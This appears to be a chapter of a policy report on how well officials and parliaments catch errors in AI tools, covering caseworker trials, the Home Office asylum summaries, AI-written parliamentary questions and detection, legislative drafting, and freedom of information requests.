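*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers similar evidence. It compares people at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on identification tasks where an AI system sometimes gave wrong advice. On easy tasks, the odds of following wrong advice were about 60 per cent lower for the West Point group than for the public. The difference could come from military training or from the kind of person who goes to West Point.

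### Experiments with language models

A language model gives its advice in fluent sentences, often with a reason, which might persuade people more than a bare score would. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs in social services* by planting errors in a chatbot's suggestions.

Researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps. These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, so they are not officials, but they need to know the same rules. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions based on common errors in real cases, such as unreported income. A control group of 31 worked without help. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, and the number of wrong ones ranged from 0 to 21 per caseworker.

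Overall, caseworkers got 49 per cent of the answers right without the chatbots' suggestions and 70 per cent with them. Even the group with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, scored 57 per cent.

But caseworkers were bad at spotting the errors. The researchers looked separately at the 35 questions for which at least some people had seen a wrong suggestion:

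| | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 75% right | 85% | 30% |
| Medium questions | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard questions | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer correctly by themselves. We can use these figures to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps. Let p be the share of its suggestions that are right. On easy questions, caseworkers who use it will get this share of answers right:

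0.85 × p + 0.30 × (1 − p)

On easy questions, this reaches the 0.75 that staff manage alone when p is about 0.82. On hard questions, the same calculation gives about 0.16. So even an inaccurate chatbot can help staff with unfamiliar rules, but a fairly accurate one can make them worse at work they already know. The estimate for easy questions is rough because it rests on only four questions. It also assumes that people treat suggestions the same way however accurate the chatbot is.

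This assumption seems to be about right. The caseworkers reported following roughly 70 per cent of the chatbot's suggestions, and this did not vary significantly with its quality. Their guesses about its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also ignored a lot of good advice, and got 35 per cent of the hard questions wrong even with a chatbot that was always right. They rejected many suggestions but couldn't tell which ones to reject, so it would be misleading to call this blind trust.

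The results also show how one wrong suggestion can mislead two people. If two caseworkers separately answer an easy question without help, both will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25). If both see the same wrong suggestion, both will be wrong about 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). This assumes that nothing else links their answers, which is optimistic because in an office the second person often knows what the first decided.

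The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, which made mistakes harder to catch because caseworkers could check the suggestion only against memory. In the Dutch experiments, the written assessment was right next to the score. This difference may explain why the results differ so much better than the difference between scores and language models does.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found in their older Dutch research that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. That finding may still hold, because Gosciak and colleagues did not test advice from a human. A confident colleague with the wrong answer might have misled caseworkers just as badly, but would probably have reached fewer of them. On selective adherence, changing a client's age or gender made no significant difference to accuracy, but the experiment did not vary ethnicity.

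In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with eight adjudicators who decide claims at Colorado's labour department. Using real past claims, the adjudicators wrote follow-up questions for people who had left their jobs and claimed unemployment benefit. In some weeks they worked without a language model, and in others a model suggested topics and drafted questions, which they could edit. Members of the department's quality team then compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

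All eight adjudicators found the tool useful. But the reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality, and the average time per questionnaire fell by only 4 seconds, which could be chance. In complicated cases, the time adjudicators saved on drafting went to editing the model's questions. This counts against the argument that convenience erodes review, which assumes that the tool leaves officials with spare time. It also shows that an agency can't judge a tool by whether its staff like it. The department's privacy rules limited the researchers to a small model that could run on the department's own computers, so a better one might have saved more time.

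Two of the adjudicators, whose questionnaires had been weaker than their colleagues', said that the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and their questionnaires did improve. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) found a similar pattern among staff at Ireland's central bank, though its results were mixed. Generative AI was less useful for data analysis than for understanding documents, possibly because staff could choose their task and many technical specialists chose data analysis, which they already did well without help.

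Nobody has followed officials for years to see whether they defer more to a language model as they get used to it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers in Los Angeles tended to use a chatbot less over a 14-week trial. This is some evidence that reliance doesn't always grow, though people may also stop using a tool because it doesn't save them enough effort.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

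The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses two language-model tools in asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the applicant's interview transcript. Asylum Policy Search answers officials' questions about the government's policy on the applicant's country. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o and write new text, so they can leave out or reword a fact that a claim depends on. All asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026.

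The government tested both tools first and published the results in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Officials with summaries reviewed interview transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster than the comparison group. The search tool saved 37 minutes of research per case. The minister, Alex Norris, repeated these figures to parliament in March 2026, according to *Asylum* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

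In the pilot, about 9 per cent of the summaries were so inaccurate or incomplete that the Home Office removed them. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reported this from documents that the campaign group Foxglove had obtained. Technical specialists reviewed every summary before use, according to another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament.

This sensibly protected the applicants in the pilot, but it meant that the pilot couldn't test whether an ordinary caseworker would notice errors in the worst summaries, because specialists had already removed them. The 23-minute figure also measures how fast officials work with summaries that somebody else has already checked. To test the caseworkers, the Home Office would have to leave some known errors in the summaries, preferably for old cases where a missed error could do no harm.

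In October 2026, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that the checks had changed since the pilot, with experts checking only 0.3 per cent of the summaries from April to July. The error rate in these spot checks was higher than in the pilot. The Home Office did not tell applicants that it had used AI to summarise their interviews, and it had no plans for an independent audit. Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it isn't neutral, but it worked from ministers' answers and letters and from six responses to freedom of information requests.

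Suppose the tool writes 10,000 summaries and 9 per cent are wrong, as in the pilot. Experts who check 0.3 per cent will read 30 summaries, about 3 of which are wrong. The other 897 or so wrong summaries will go undetected unless a caseworker notices them. A small random sample can still give a useful estimate of the error rate if it includes enough summaries, but it can't correct errors in the summaries the experts don't read.

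Open Rights Group also claims there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries, but this is hard to reconcile with its own account of the spot checks. It is probably fairer to say that nobody except the caseworker routinely checks a summary before she relies on it.

The Home Office says it relies on caseworkers to catch the summary tool's mistakes. Norris told parliament on 28 April 2026 that the department had designed the tool around the "Human in the Loop" principle, according to Parallel Parliament. He said decision-makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim because it is only an aid. He said this several months before Open Rights Group published its findings.

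The pilot's saving of 23 minutes, or 32 per cent, implies that officials took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without the tool and 49 with it. They therefore probably did more than read the summary, which counts in the Home Office's favour. But they knew they were in a trial and may have taken more care than usual, as Colorado's adjudicators may have done. The Home Office could find out by measuring how long caseworkers spend on transcripts now. If the time has fallen to 15 minutes, they are mostly reading what the model wrote.

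Norris's answer also matches Green's description of false security quite closely. The Home Office defends a tool with a known error rate by pointing to human review, but its pilot did not measure how well caseworkers review the tool's output.

The applicant knows what she said in the interview and would be more likely than anyone else to notice a missing fact. At present she doesn't know the summary exists. Showing it to her would give the caseworker a check that doesn't depend on the model, though many applicants would need a translation and some would be too frightened to complain.

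### Sorted responses and invented references

The British government also uses Consult, a language-model tool that sorts responses to public consultations by theme. According to government figures cited in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

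Twenty-two hours is about 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,000 responses, so the experts can't have read them all. That matters less than it would in an asylum case, because ministers will still have roughly the right picture of public opinion if Consult puts a few hundred responses under the wrong theme. The experts can therefore check a sample and correct the categories. But an asylum seeker whose own summary is wrong isn't helped by the accuracy of other people's summaries.

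Checking a sample is likely to miss rare but important responses. Suppose three engineers independently point out that a proposed rule would make a certain kind of pipe unsafe. Consult might put their responses under "concerns about cost", and a check of 1,000 random responses would have only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the three. An official who read everything might also have been too tired to notice them, but she would have had the chance. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still need to check whether the themes are accurate. They can do this if the government saves the original responses and lets outsiders sort them again.

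South Africa's communications department published a draft AI policy for public comment and withdrew it in 2026 because it cited sources that did not exist. Officials had missed these errors, although anyone could have found them by searching for the titles.

The minister, Solly Malatsi, told a parliamentary committee that nobody had checked the references one by one, ITWeb reported. The department's most senior official said staff had used ChatGPT to edit the document. Malatsi said there had been no sign of undeclared AI use at any stage, and that the department had no system for detecting undisclosed use. He accepted that he was partly responsible for the lack of oversight.

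In this case the department had enough time to check the references, and a junior official with a search engine could have caught the invented ones, but nobody had the job of looking. Several people probably read the draft, and each could assume that somebody else had checked. The department suspended two officials while it investigated, and members of parliament worried that it was using them as scapegoats. The department plans to publish a new version of the policy for comment in January 2027, with help from an unpaid panel of experts, who may well improve it.

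### What Irish departments forbid

A government can also avoid the problem of checking a model's text by forbidding officials to use it for certain documents. Many Irish departments do this. Ged Nash, a Labour member of the Irish parliament, asked ministers about their rules in a series of written questions, and The Irish Times collected the answers:

| Department | What AI may not do | What staff may use it for |
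|---|---|---|
| Finance | Generate official content such as memos for government, ministerial speeches and answers to parliamentary questions | As an aid only |
| Transport | Draft answers to parliamentary questions or to representations from the public | First drafts of some official documents, which staff review and edit |
| Enterprise | Replace the judgement of staff | Research, first drafts and support for decisions |
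| Children | Draft any departmental material without human oversight | Approved tools, if staff disclose any content that AI generated |
| Health | Directly create official documents | Work with an approved business case and a risk assessment |
| Agriculture | Write policy documents, speeches, press releases, parliamentary answers or other official documents | No use described |

Most of these rules protect the documents in which the government answers to somebody else. An official who writes the minister's reply herself has to find out the facts and is more likely to notice when they don't fit. The ban is therefore a better safeguard than checking a model's draft afterwards, as long as people obey it.

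Irish government departments said much the same in August, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026). (TDs are members of the lower house of the Irish parliament.) But a department's description of its rules is weak evidence of what its staff do. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's research service, interviewed 31 people in eight public administrations across the EU and found that civil servants often experiment with commercial AI tools outside official channels. Officials can properly review a model's output only if they know that a model wrote it, which South Africa's department learned too late.

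It can also be hard to tell whether AI wrote an official reply or only helped with it. South Dublin County Council denies using AI to generate automated responses, according to The Echo's *‘We do not use ‘AI’ to generate automated responses’*. Its staff deal with all queries and a manager approves the replies, but it lets some staff use Microsoft's Copilot to help create content. Mark Ward, a TD, asked the council about its use of AI because the wording of some replies seemed odd, and he said several made no sense. He said the council told him that 25 staff could use AI for content that included replies to elected members. If a model wrote the replies, the manager who approved them missed problems that Ward noticed after ten years of reading the council's letters.

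Irish officials may soon come under more pressure to use these tools. The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026) reports that a November 2026 paper for a cabinet committee said AI should prompt a rethink of how government operates and reduce waiting times. Those aims need not conflict with a ban on model-written answers to parliament, but staff can follow a ban more easily when they have time to write the answers themselves.

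### What a reviewer needs

Independent evidence probably matters most in helping officials catch a model's mistakes. The Dutch participants had a second source, and about four in five acted on it. The Los Angeles caseworkers had none, and wrong suggestions cut their accuracy even on questions they would normally get right. No experiment has varied access to evidence while keeping everything else the same, so this is an inference from very different studies. But it fits the cases in which outsiders corrected governments, where pay records and error logs revealed mistakes that a second look at the agency's own figures had not.

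An official needs time to use that evidence. In the Colorado trial, reviewers compared questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI with those the department had originally sent for the same claims. They preferred the trial versions 56 per cent of the time and the originals 26 per cent. The adjudicators had no backlog during the trial, which Magesh and colleagues suggest as one reason. They also suggest that the adjudicators may have been better than average or may have taken more care because researchers were watching. More time does not help if nobody uses it to check, as in South Africa.

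Officials also need the authority to overrule the model, in practice as well as on paper. Robodebt's lawyers were right but had no power to stop the scheme. Participants in the Dutch experiments could reject the score without explaining themselves. A caseworker who has to write a page to reject an output, but can accept it with a click, will probably accept more outputs, including more wrong ones. Ireland's enterprise department says that its staff remain "100 per cent responsible for all outputs". Holding them responsible is fair only if they can refuse to use an output and have time to check it.

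Of these conditions, agencies seem most likely to neglect feedback. The Los Angeles caseworkers never learned which of their chatbot's suggestions had been wrong, so they could not tell how good it was. Asylum caseworkers also get little feedback. If experts check 0.3 per cent of summaries at random, they will check, on average, about one a year for a caseworker who uses 300. She may learn of other mistakes when an applicant wins an appeal, but only if somebody tells her the result and works out whether the summary caused the wrong decision.

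Feedback has to show people when the model was right as well as when it was wrong. After the benefits scandal, Dutch civil servants trusted algorithms less in general, which would help if a system was unreliable but do harm if it worked well. A caseworker who sees the correct answer to a few dozen of her own cases each year, including some where she wrongly rejected the model's advice, could learn which kinds of output to doubt.

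## Parliaments that write and answer with language models

Several Irish departments keep AI out of their answers to parliament. British departments may use it, and some British MPs use it to write speeches and perhaps questions. MPs can send ministers written questions, which the government should answer on the record. These questions are one of the easiest ways to find out what a department is doing. But MPs could learn less from them if AI helps MPs send more questions than officials can properly answer, or if it writes answers that nobody has checked.

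### How a written question works

Suppose Joan Pike's MP suspects other people have lost money in the same way. She could ask the minister how many claimants' payments fell to zero in March after an employer corrected a pay figure. She or her staff would enter the question on MemberHub, the House of Commons' online system. Clerks in the Table Office, which processes MPs' questions, would check that it sought information or pressed for action, that the minister was responsible for the subject and that the government hadn't already answered it. Officials would then draft a reply for a minister to approve, and parliament would publish it.

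If the answer is 2,000, everyone can see that Joan's case wasn't an isolated mistake. If the minister replies that the department doesn't collect this figure, journalists and auditors learn that a record is missing. If he says there were no such cases, he will have to explain himself when somebody finds one, because British ministers are expected to resign if they knowingly mislead parliament. A written question can therefore help detect an error and make someone answer for it, but it can't force the agency to correct it.

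The answer also depends on which records officials search. An official who searches the payroll data would find the double entries. If he instead asks a language model to search the caseworkers' summaries, he will probably find nothing, because the summaries give only the wrong total.

Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should withhold information only when releasing it would be against the public interest, a rule that Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House of Commons, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Leader of the House* (2026). They can also decline to answer if finding the information would cost more than £850 (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026). This limit is 140 per cent of the £600 limit for freedom of information requests, rounded to the nearest £50.

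MPs have no formal appeal against a minister's poor answer. Farrah Bhatti, who heads the Table Office, explained in the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 10 June that her staff can judge only the questions, because they act on the Speaker's authority and the Speaker isn't responsible for what ministers say. A dissatisfied MP can ask again, complain in the chamber or apply for a debate.

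### Why MPs ask twice as many questions

The government answered 80,810 written questions from MPs in 2025, at an average cost of £219, according to the Procedure Committee (2026), a cross-party group of MPs that examines how the Commons works. The number of questions had doubled in a year. The figures below come from Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), a submission to the committee's inquiry. Early day motions are short statements that MPs publish and sign to draw attention to an issue, and parliament hardly ever debates them.

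| Period | Written questions per sitting day | Share that follow up an earlier answer | Early day motions per sitting day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2024 sessions | 296 | Not given | 8.5 |
| July–December 2024 | 317 | 5.4% | 8.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 451 | 7.9% | 10.3 |
| July–December 2025 | 604 | 6.8% | 15.3 |

By autumn 2025, 30 MPs had submitted 38 per cent of that year's written parliamentary questions, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Table Office relating to Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), a summary of official letters. One MP had submitted 2,866, more than half of them while parliament was in recess.

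But these MPs account for less than a quarter of the increase. The top ten asked 22.4 per cent of questions in the first half of 2025 and 22.6 per cent in the second. Their questions rose from about 101 per sitting day to about 136, so they added 35 of the 153 extra questions a day.

Opposition MPs mostly blame poor answers for the extra questions. The Conservative frontbencher Alex Burghart said in the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 15 April that an MP who gets nine non-answers to ten questions suspects the government of hiding something and digs deeper. The Hansard Society tested this by counting questions that formally refer to an earlier answer. There were about 1,180 in the second half of 2024 and 2,590 a year later, an increase that accounts for only about 9 per cent of the extra questions.

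This test misses MPs who rephrase a question without mentioning the first answer. It also misses those who split one long question into several short ones because they get more information that way, as Wendy Chamberlain, the Liberal Democrats' chief whip, told the committee some of her colleagues do. Poor answers could therefore matter more than the 9 per cent suggests. But they can't explain why early day motions nearly doubled, since ministers don't answer those.

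The Table Office has also become less strict. When clerks see a problem with a question, they ask the MP to discuss it. Nick Beech, the office's acting deputy head, told the committee that they used to do this with 25 per cent of questions, but did so with 15 per cent in the last session and 6 per cent in the current one. (The office's letters give a lower figure, about 12.5 per cent, for 2019 to 2024.) Even if MPs had dropped every question the clerks queried, a fall from 25 to 6 per cent would let through only about a quarter more questions (0.94 ÷ 0.75 = 1.25), so less filtering explains at most a small part of a doubling.

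New MPs are a more plausible cause. Campbell said in the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 24 June that 80 per cent of MPs have less than six years' experience. He also described an "arms race" in which MPs think asking more questions makes them look better. Websites that publish the totals may encourage this. The Hansard Society found that the number of questions doesn't usually increase after an election, but the turnover in 2024 was unusually high. If inexperience were the only cause, the number should level off as the new MPs settle in, but it was still rising fast at the end of their first full year.

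AI probably contributed to the increase, but nobody has measured how much. Campbell thought it might be one reason. Chamberlain wasn't convinced, and quoted a colleague who said that writing the prompt would take longer than writing the question. That is true of a single question but not of twenty similar ones about different hospitals. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost two years before the number of questions started to climb, so the technology alone didn't cause the increase. AI and new MPs may have caused it together, because many of the MPs who use AI most in their speeches entered parliament in 2024.

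Researchers could examine this more directly by comparing MPs whose speeches contain a lot of AI text with MPs whose speeches contain none. If AI is an important cause, the number of questions should have risen faster in the first group. The comparison would need to allow for ambition, since an MP who wants to be noticed may both use AI and ask more questions.

### Late answers and the new limits

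Departments are supposed to answer 85 per cent of written questions on time, according to the Procedure Committee. For an ordinary question published on a Monday, that normally means by the Tuesday of the following week. MPs can also name the day they want an answer.

The housing ministry answered 73 per cent of named-day questions and 76 per cent of ordinary ones on time in the year to November 2025, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Chair to the Ministry of Housing* (2026). The ministry blamed a 169 per cent increase in questions since the 2023–24 session. At the Cabinet Office, the share answered on time fell from 69 to 66 per cent for named-day questions but rose from 73 to 75 per cent for ordinary ones, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Chair to the Cabinet Office* (2026). The energy department was also getting more questions but answered nearly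 all of them on time, so volume can't be the whole explanation.

In its report of 15 September 2026, the Procedure Committee proposed keeping the limit of 20 electronic questions per MP on each sitting day and ending the exemption for recesses of a week or longer. Under its proposals, an MP could submit 20 questions in a recess of up to a week and 10 more for each extra week. Self (2026) reports in *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions* that the government accepted the proposals in November and promised a motion to put them into effect, but the House still had to vote on it.

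MPs submitted almost 6,500 questions during the 2026 summer recess, and seven of them submitted more than half, about 460 each. The new rule would have limited each MP to 70, so those seven could have submitted at most 490 in total.

A limit on questions forces MPs to decide which ones matter, whether the extra questions come from AI, ambitious staff or anything else. However, it does nothing to improve the answers. Burghart feared that the government would let MPs use up their allowance on questions it had no intention of answering properly. Labour MPs who asked any questions in the second half of 2025 submitted 34 each on average, compared with 124 for MPs from other parties, so a stricter limit would mainly restrict the government's critics.

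Critics of the limit also point out that MPs have few other ways to get a guaranteed reply. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative frontbencher, said he had recently applied to ask 87 questions in the chamber and only 3 had been successful. He accused the government of hiding from scrutiny. But the limit would still let an MP send 100 electronic questions in a normal sitting week and hand in more on paper, so it does not look like an attempt to silence anyone.

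### AI in the Table Office and the ministries

The Commons introduced its own AI tool in spring 2026. It lists earlier questions whose text is at least 80 per cent similar to a new one, and a clerk decides whether the new question breaks the rule against repetition. Bhatti said that one MP had submitted 16 questions in a day, and that 7 of them repeated questions the MP had asked in previous weeks or months.

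Two questions can be worded similarly without being duplicates. "How many claimants lost their payment in March?" differs by one word from the same question about April, but the answer may be very different. If a clerk wrongly rejects the second question as a duplicate, the MP will know and can object. This makes the tool fairly safe, unlike the Home Office's asylum summaries, which applicants don't know about. When the tool misses a duplicate, departments do extra work, but nobody loses information.

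Kevin Hollinrake, a Conservative MP, had already asked about the tool and received an answer in May. He then asked what the House authorities had done to assess its accuracy. The reply in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) explained the 80 per cent threshold, said that the Table Office found the tool helpful, and offered MPs a demonstration. It did not give an error rate or say whether anyone had tested the tool.

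The housing ministry uses AI to allocate incoming questions to teams. This can save time, since a question may otherwise pass between several teams before one accepts it. The ministry answered about 77 per cent of questions on time in the first two months of 2026, only slightly better than before. It had also trained staff and begun weekly performance reports, so we can't tell what the AI contributed.

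Which department answers a question can affect the content of the answer as well as its timing. Chamberlain's office asked two departments about rising fuel costs for fishing boats, and the energy department replied about fuel costs for drivers. Chamberlain didn't suggest that AI was involved. The fishing press noticed the mistake, but a fluent answer to the wrong question could easily go unchallenged on a less familiar subject.

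Using AI to write the answers is riskier. Campbell assumed that the government's AI guidance covers this and expected departments to use AI, but he gave no figures. The Procedure Committee accepts AI as a drafting aid as long as MPs and ministers keep full responsibility for what they ask and answer. Burghart took the same view and warned against ministers later blaming the AI for a misleading reply.

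Holding ministers responsible is fair, because they can order their departments to hire more staff or to stop using the tool. But it doesn't ensure that anyone has compared the answer with the records. Campbell said that as a Home Office minister he read and approved every answer in his name. The housing ministry has received more than 11,000 questions since July 2024, or roughly 40 per sitting day. If five ministers shared them equally, each would have a manageable eight a day. But the ministry received over 300 on the first day after one recess. At three minutes each, just reading a minister's share of 60 would take three hours.

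Figures from the education department suggest that its ministers read the drafts. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that ministers had 12 per cent of draft answers rewritten, up from 9 per cent, while the share that political advisers sent back fell from 19 to 12 per cent. If the department started using a language model, a fall in rewrites would be as hard to interpret as a fall in appeals. The department could learn more by having officials who hadn't seen the drafts answer a sample of the same questions from the original records.

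### How much parliamentary text AI writes

Journalists and researchers have tried to measure AI use by running parliamentary records through detection software. In September 2026 The Economist reported that AI drafts one in ten words spoken in Britain's parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. The newspaper used Pangram, which is trained to recognise AI-written text, on contributions of more than 100 words, according to CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026).

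Pangram's developers claim that it wrongly flags one human text in 24,000. Researchers at the University of Chicago also found an error rate close to zero on longer texts, and the program flagged hardly any speeches from before ChatGPT. At the claimed rate, 10,000 human-written speeches would produce less than one false alarm on average, so false alarms couldn't explain the one in ten.

This is weaker evidence against a particular MP. Some people write like a chatbot, and a program that wrongly flags one of their speeches will probably wrongly flag others, so ten flagged speeches by one person are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Pangram flagged about a quarter of one MP's speeches. When The Economist contacted him, he denied using AI at work. MPs often leave speechwriting to their staff, who may have used AI without his knowledge.

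Peter Barclay and colleagues at Edinburgh Napier University and Sweden's Chalmers University of Technology instead looked for phrases and word combinations that language models use more often than people do. LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* reports that they found AI-assisted content in 243 of 4,200 Westminster speeches, or just under 6 per cent, but gives no error rate. This doesn't contradict The Economist's figure, because The Economist counted words rather than speeches, and AI use increased during the period the researchers studied. They also found AI text in nearly 10 per cent of motions in the Swedish parliament in 2025–26.

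Parliamentary questions matter more than speeches for correcting a government, because a minister doesn't have to answer a speech. The most relevant figures come from Belgium. The Brussels Times' *Belgian lawmakers are increasingly using AI to write questions for government* reports that the newspaper Het Nieuwsblad ran 491 written questions in Dutch through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram classified 22.5 per cent of them as entirely AI-written and another 20.4 per cent as partly so. It also found AI text in 7.7 per cent of the ministers' replies.

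Because Pangram might be less accurate in Dutch than in English, the newspaper tested it on hundreds of questions and answers from 2022. Pangram classified them all as human. If there were 300 of them, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of false alarms is below 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag at most about five of the 491 newer questions, but it classified around 110 of them as entirely AI-written.

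This study would be hard to repeat in Britain because the typical Westminster question is a single sentence that starts with a set formula, which gives a detector very little text to analyse. Detectors also miss uses of AI that leave no text. For example, Scott Reid, a Canadian MP, told reporters that he had used AI during a debate to find out which rule a heckler was breaking.

Even a perfect detector could only identify who or what wrote the words, not whether an MP chose the subject, understood the reply or received a true one. A question written by AI can still be useful, for example by exposing a fault in a benefits program. MPs can also write pointless questions without AI. Campbell's example of a waste of money was a question about which budget had paid for the cat flap at 10 Downing Street, and he didn't suggest that a machine had written it.

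AI use matters more in replies than in questions. An official who receives a badly written question can ask what it means or answer a narrower version, but an MP who receives a false answer may have no other source to compare it with. The 7.7 per cent figure for replies in Belgium therefore deserves more attention than the much higher figure for questions, although in some of those replies a model may only have phrased facts that an official had checked.

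AI could also indirectly help MPs to detect errors. Sarah Hall, a Labour MP, told The Economist that every half hour she saves on speechwriting is half an hour more for her constituents. An MP could use that time to meet several people in Joan's position, but may learn less about benefits than by preparing a speech on them herself.

### Drafting laws and checking them

Some parliaments use AI to help prepare legislation. The Italian Chamber of Deputies has a tool that helps members draft amendments, and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has one that finds earlier bills similar to a new proposal. In New Zealand, the office that drafts government bills has tested generative AI on the notes that explain them. These tools carry different risks. A legislator who gets a list of similar bills can open each one and judge it. A mistake in an explanatory note may mislead readers but doesn't normally change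 the law, while one in an amendment can become law if nobody notices it before the vote.

A tool for writing amendments could also produce too many of them, although that problem is older than language models. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used a computer program to generate about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. The Senate's president refused to consider them. The amendments were easy to recognise as obstruction because they differed only trivially. A language model could write a few thousand that all looked serious, and officials would have to read them before they could reject any.

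An analysis mentioned in The Economist found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's parliament. This doesn't tell us whether AI wrote legal clauses or background paragraphs, or whether the proposals contained more mistakes than before. To find out about the mistakes, somebody would have to compare how often parliament later corrected laws with and without AI text.

A case from Estonia is evidence that AI can also strengthen review. A citizen's AI tool flagged errors that officials had missed in draft legislation. This task suits a language model unusually well because the draft is public and the tool can point to a particular clause, which a lawyer can then read and judge. Errors are also cheapest to correct at the draft stage, before the law has cost anyone money.

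False alarms matter less here than in a benefits decision. Suppose the tool flags 40 passages in a long bill and only 4 contain real errors. A lawyer who spends 10 minutes on each passage would find all four in just under seven hours, which is little time to spend preventing four mistakes in a law. The danger would be treating a bill as sound because the tool found nothing. If the ministry drafted the bill with the same model, the tool might well miss that model's errors.

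A single case doesn't show how often such tools work. Parliaments could test them cheaply on old bills that later had to be amended to fix errors. The bills would have to be absent from the model's training data, since it might otherwise reproduce the known correction rather than find the mistake.

AI can also help a parliament chase answers. In October 2026 the Speaker in Mauritius said that ministers had delivered 95 of the 113 written replies they owed parliament in the current session. The assembly is preparing an automated system that will use AI to track the rest, according to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice*. A spreadsheet could track 18 missing replies, but it would be much less useful for finding which of 80,000 British answers failed to address the question.

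### Did more questions produce more disclosure?

Nobody has measured how much new information MPs got from the extra questions. They probably learned somewhat more, but almost certainly not twice as much.

Only a large fall in quality would cancel out the increase in quantity. Suppose ministers gave useful answers to 40 per cent of 40,000 questions, or 16,000. With 80,000 questions, the total would fall only if they gave useful answers to fewer than 20 per cent. The roughly stable share of follow-up questions is weak evidence that answers haven't become that much worse. However, MPs who repeat questions or split one into several can increase the number of answers without learning much new.

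Better evidence shows that some questions fail to obtain information that the government could release. Burghart told the committee that his party had spent about five months asking in written questions how the government had spent money on refurbishing Downing Street, without success, and had then obtained the details through a freedom of information request. Campbell agreed that such inconsistencies should not exist, and suggested that they arise partly because departments handle the two kinds of request in separate systems with different deadlines. The committee recommended that departments never withhold from an MP anything they would have to release to a member of the public.

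The committee also wants a public website that shows each month how well every department answers questions. If the site measures only punctuality, a department could improve its score by sending empty answers on time, and a language model would make that very easy. Campbell called it short-sighted to send an answer that doesn't address the question, because the MP will ask again.

Researchers could measure disclosure by drawing 400 questions at random from each of two years, 2023 and 2025. People who didn't know the year would read each answer and decide whether it gave the information requested, refused with a proper reason or did neither. They would also check whether the information was already public and count repeated facts only once. With these samples, each percentage would be accurate to within about five points. The researchers could then multiply the share of answers that disclosed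 something new by the number of questions that year to see whether the total had grown.

Researchers could then submit the unanswered questions as freedom of information requests. If the departments released the information, they already had it and could have given it to the MP. If they refused these requests too, using freedom of information instead of a parliamentary question wouldn't have helped. The best way to find out whether language models make ministers' answers less informative would be to run this test separately on answers that officials drafted with and without AI, but departments would first have to record which answers were drafted with AI.

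## The press and access to government records

Reporters depend on freedom of information requests more than MPs do, because ministers don't have to answer newspapers' questions. But a request is seldom enough on its own. To expose the fault in Joan Pike's benefit, a reporter would need a reason to look, such as a tip from a clerk or a few letters with the same odd figure. She would then need a record that proves the error, somebody who can explain how the program produces it, and a claimant who agrees to be named, because few people will read a story that is only about payroll data.

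Automation makes it harder for reporters to get tips, spot patterns, and find people who can explain a decision or will talk about their own case. An agency with fewer clerks has fewer people who might notice a problem and tell a reporter. When a language model words each letter differently, reporters have to look for patterns in figures rather than phrases. The only people who can explain a risk score may work for its supplier. Claimants may not know they have a score, or may not want their neighbours to read about a fraud investigation.

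People also can't complain about a tool they don't know about. In February 2025 Bre Garcia emailed the city of Bellingham, in Washington state, because nobody had ploughed the snow on her street. She found the city's reply dismissive. Sanford (2025) reports in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* that a city employee had pasted her email into ChatGPT and added four words to the result. Garcia learned this only when reporters sent her a screenshot. They had the record first and used it to find her, the reverse of the usual order.

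### Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. On 14 January 2025 the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, working for New Scientist, asked for his whole ChatGPT history. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) refused four weeks later. According to DSIT's *Response* (2025), the file mixed private chats with official ones, and separating them would take more than 24 hours of work and so exceed the £600 cost limit. But officials suggested a narrower request within the limit, for a plain text copy of the prompts Kyle typed in his work as secretary of state and ChatGPT's answers. Stokel-Walker made that request the same day and received the text a month later.

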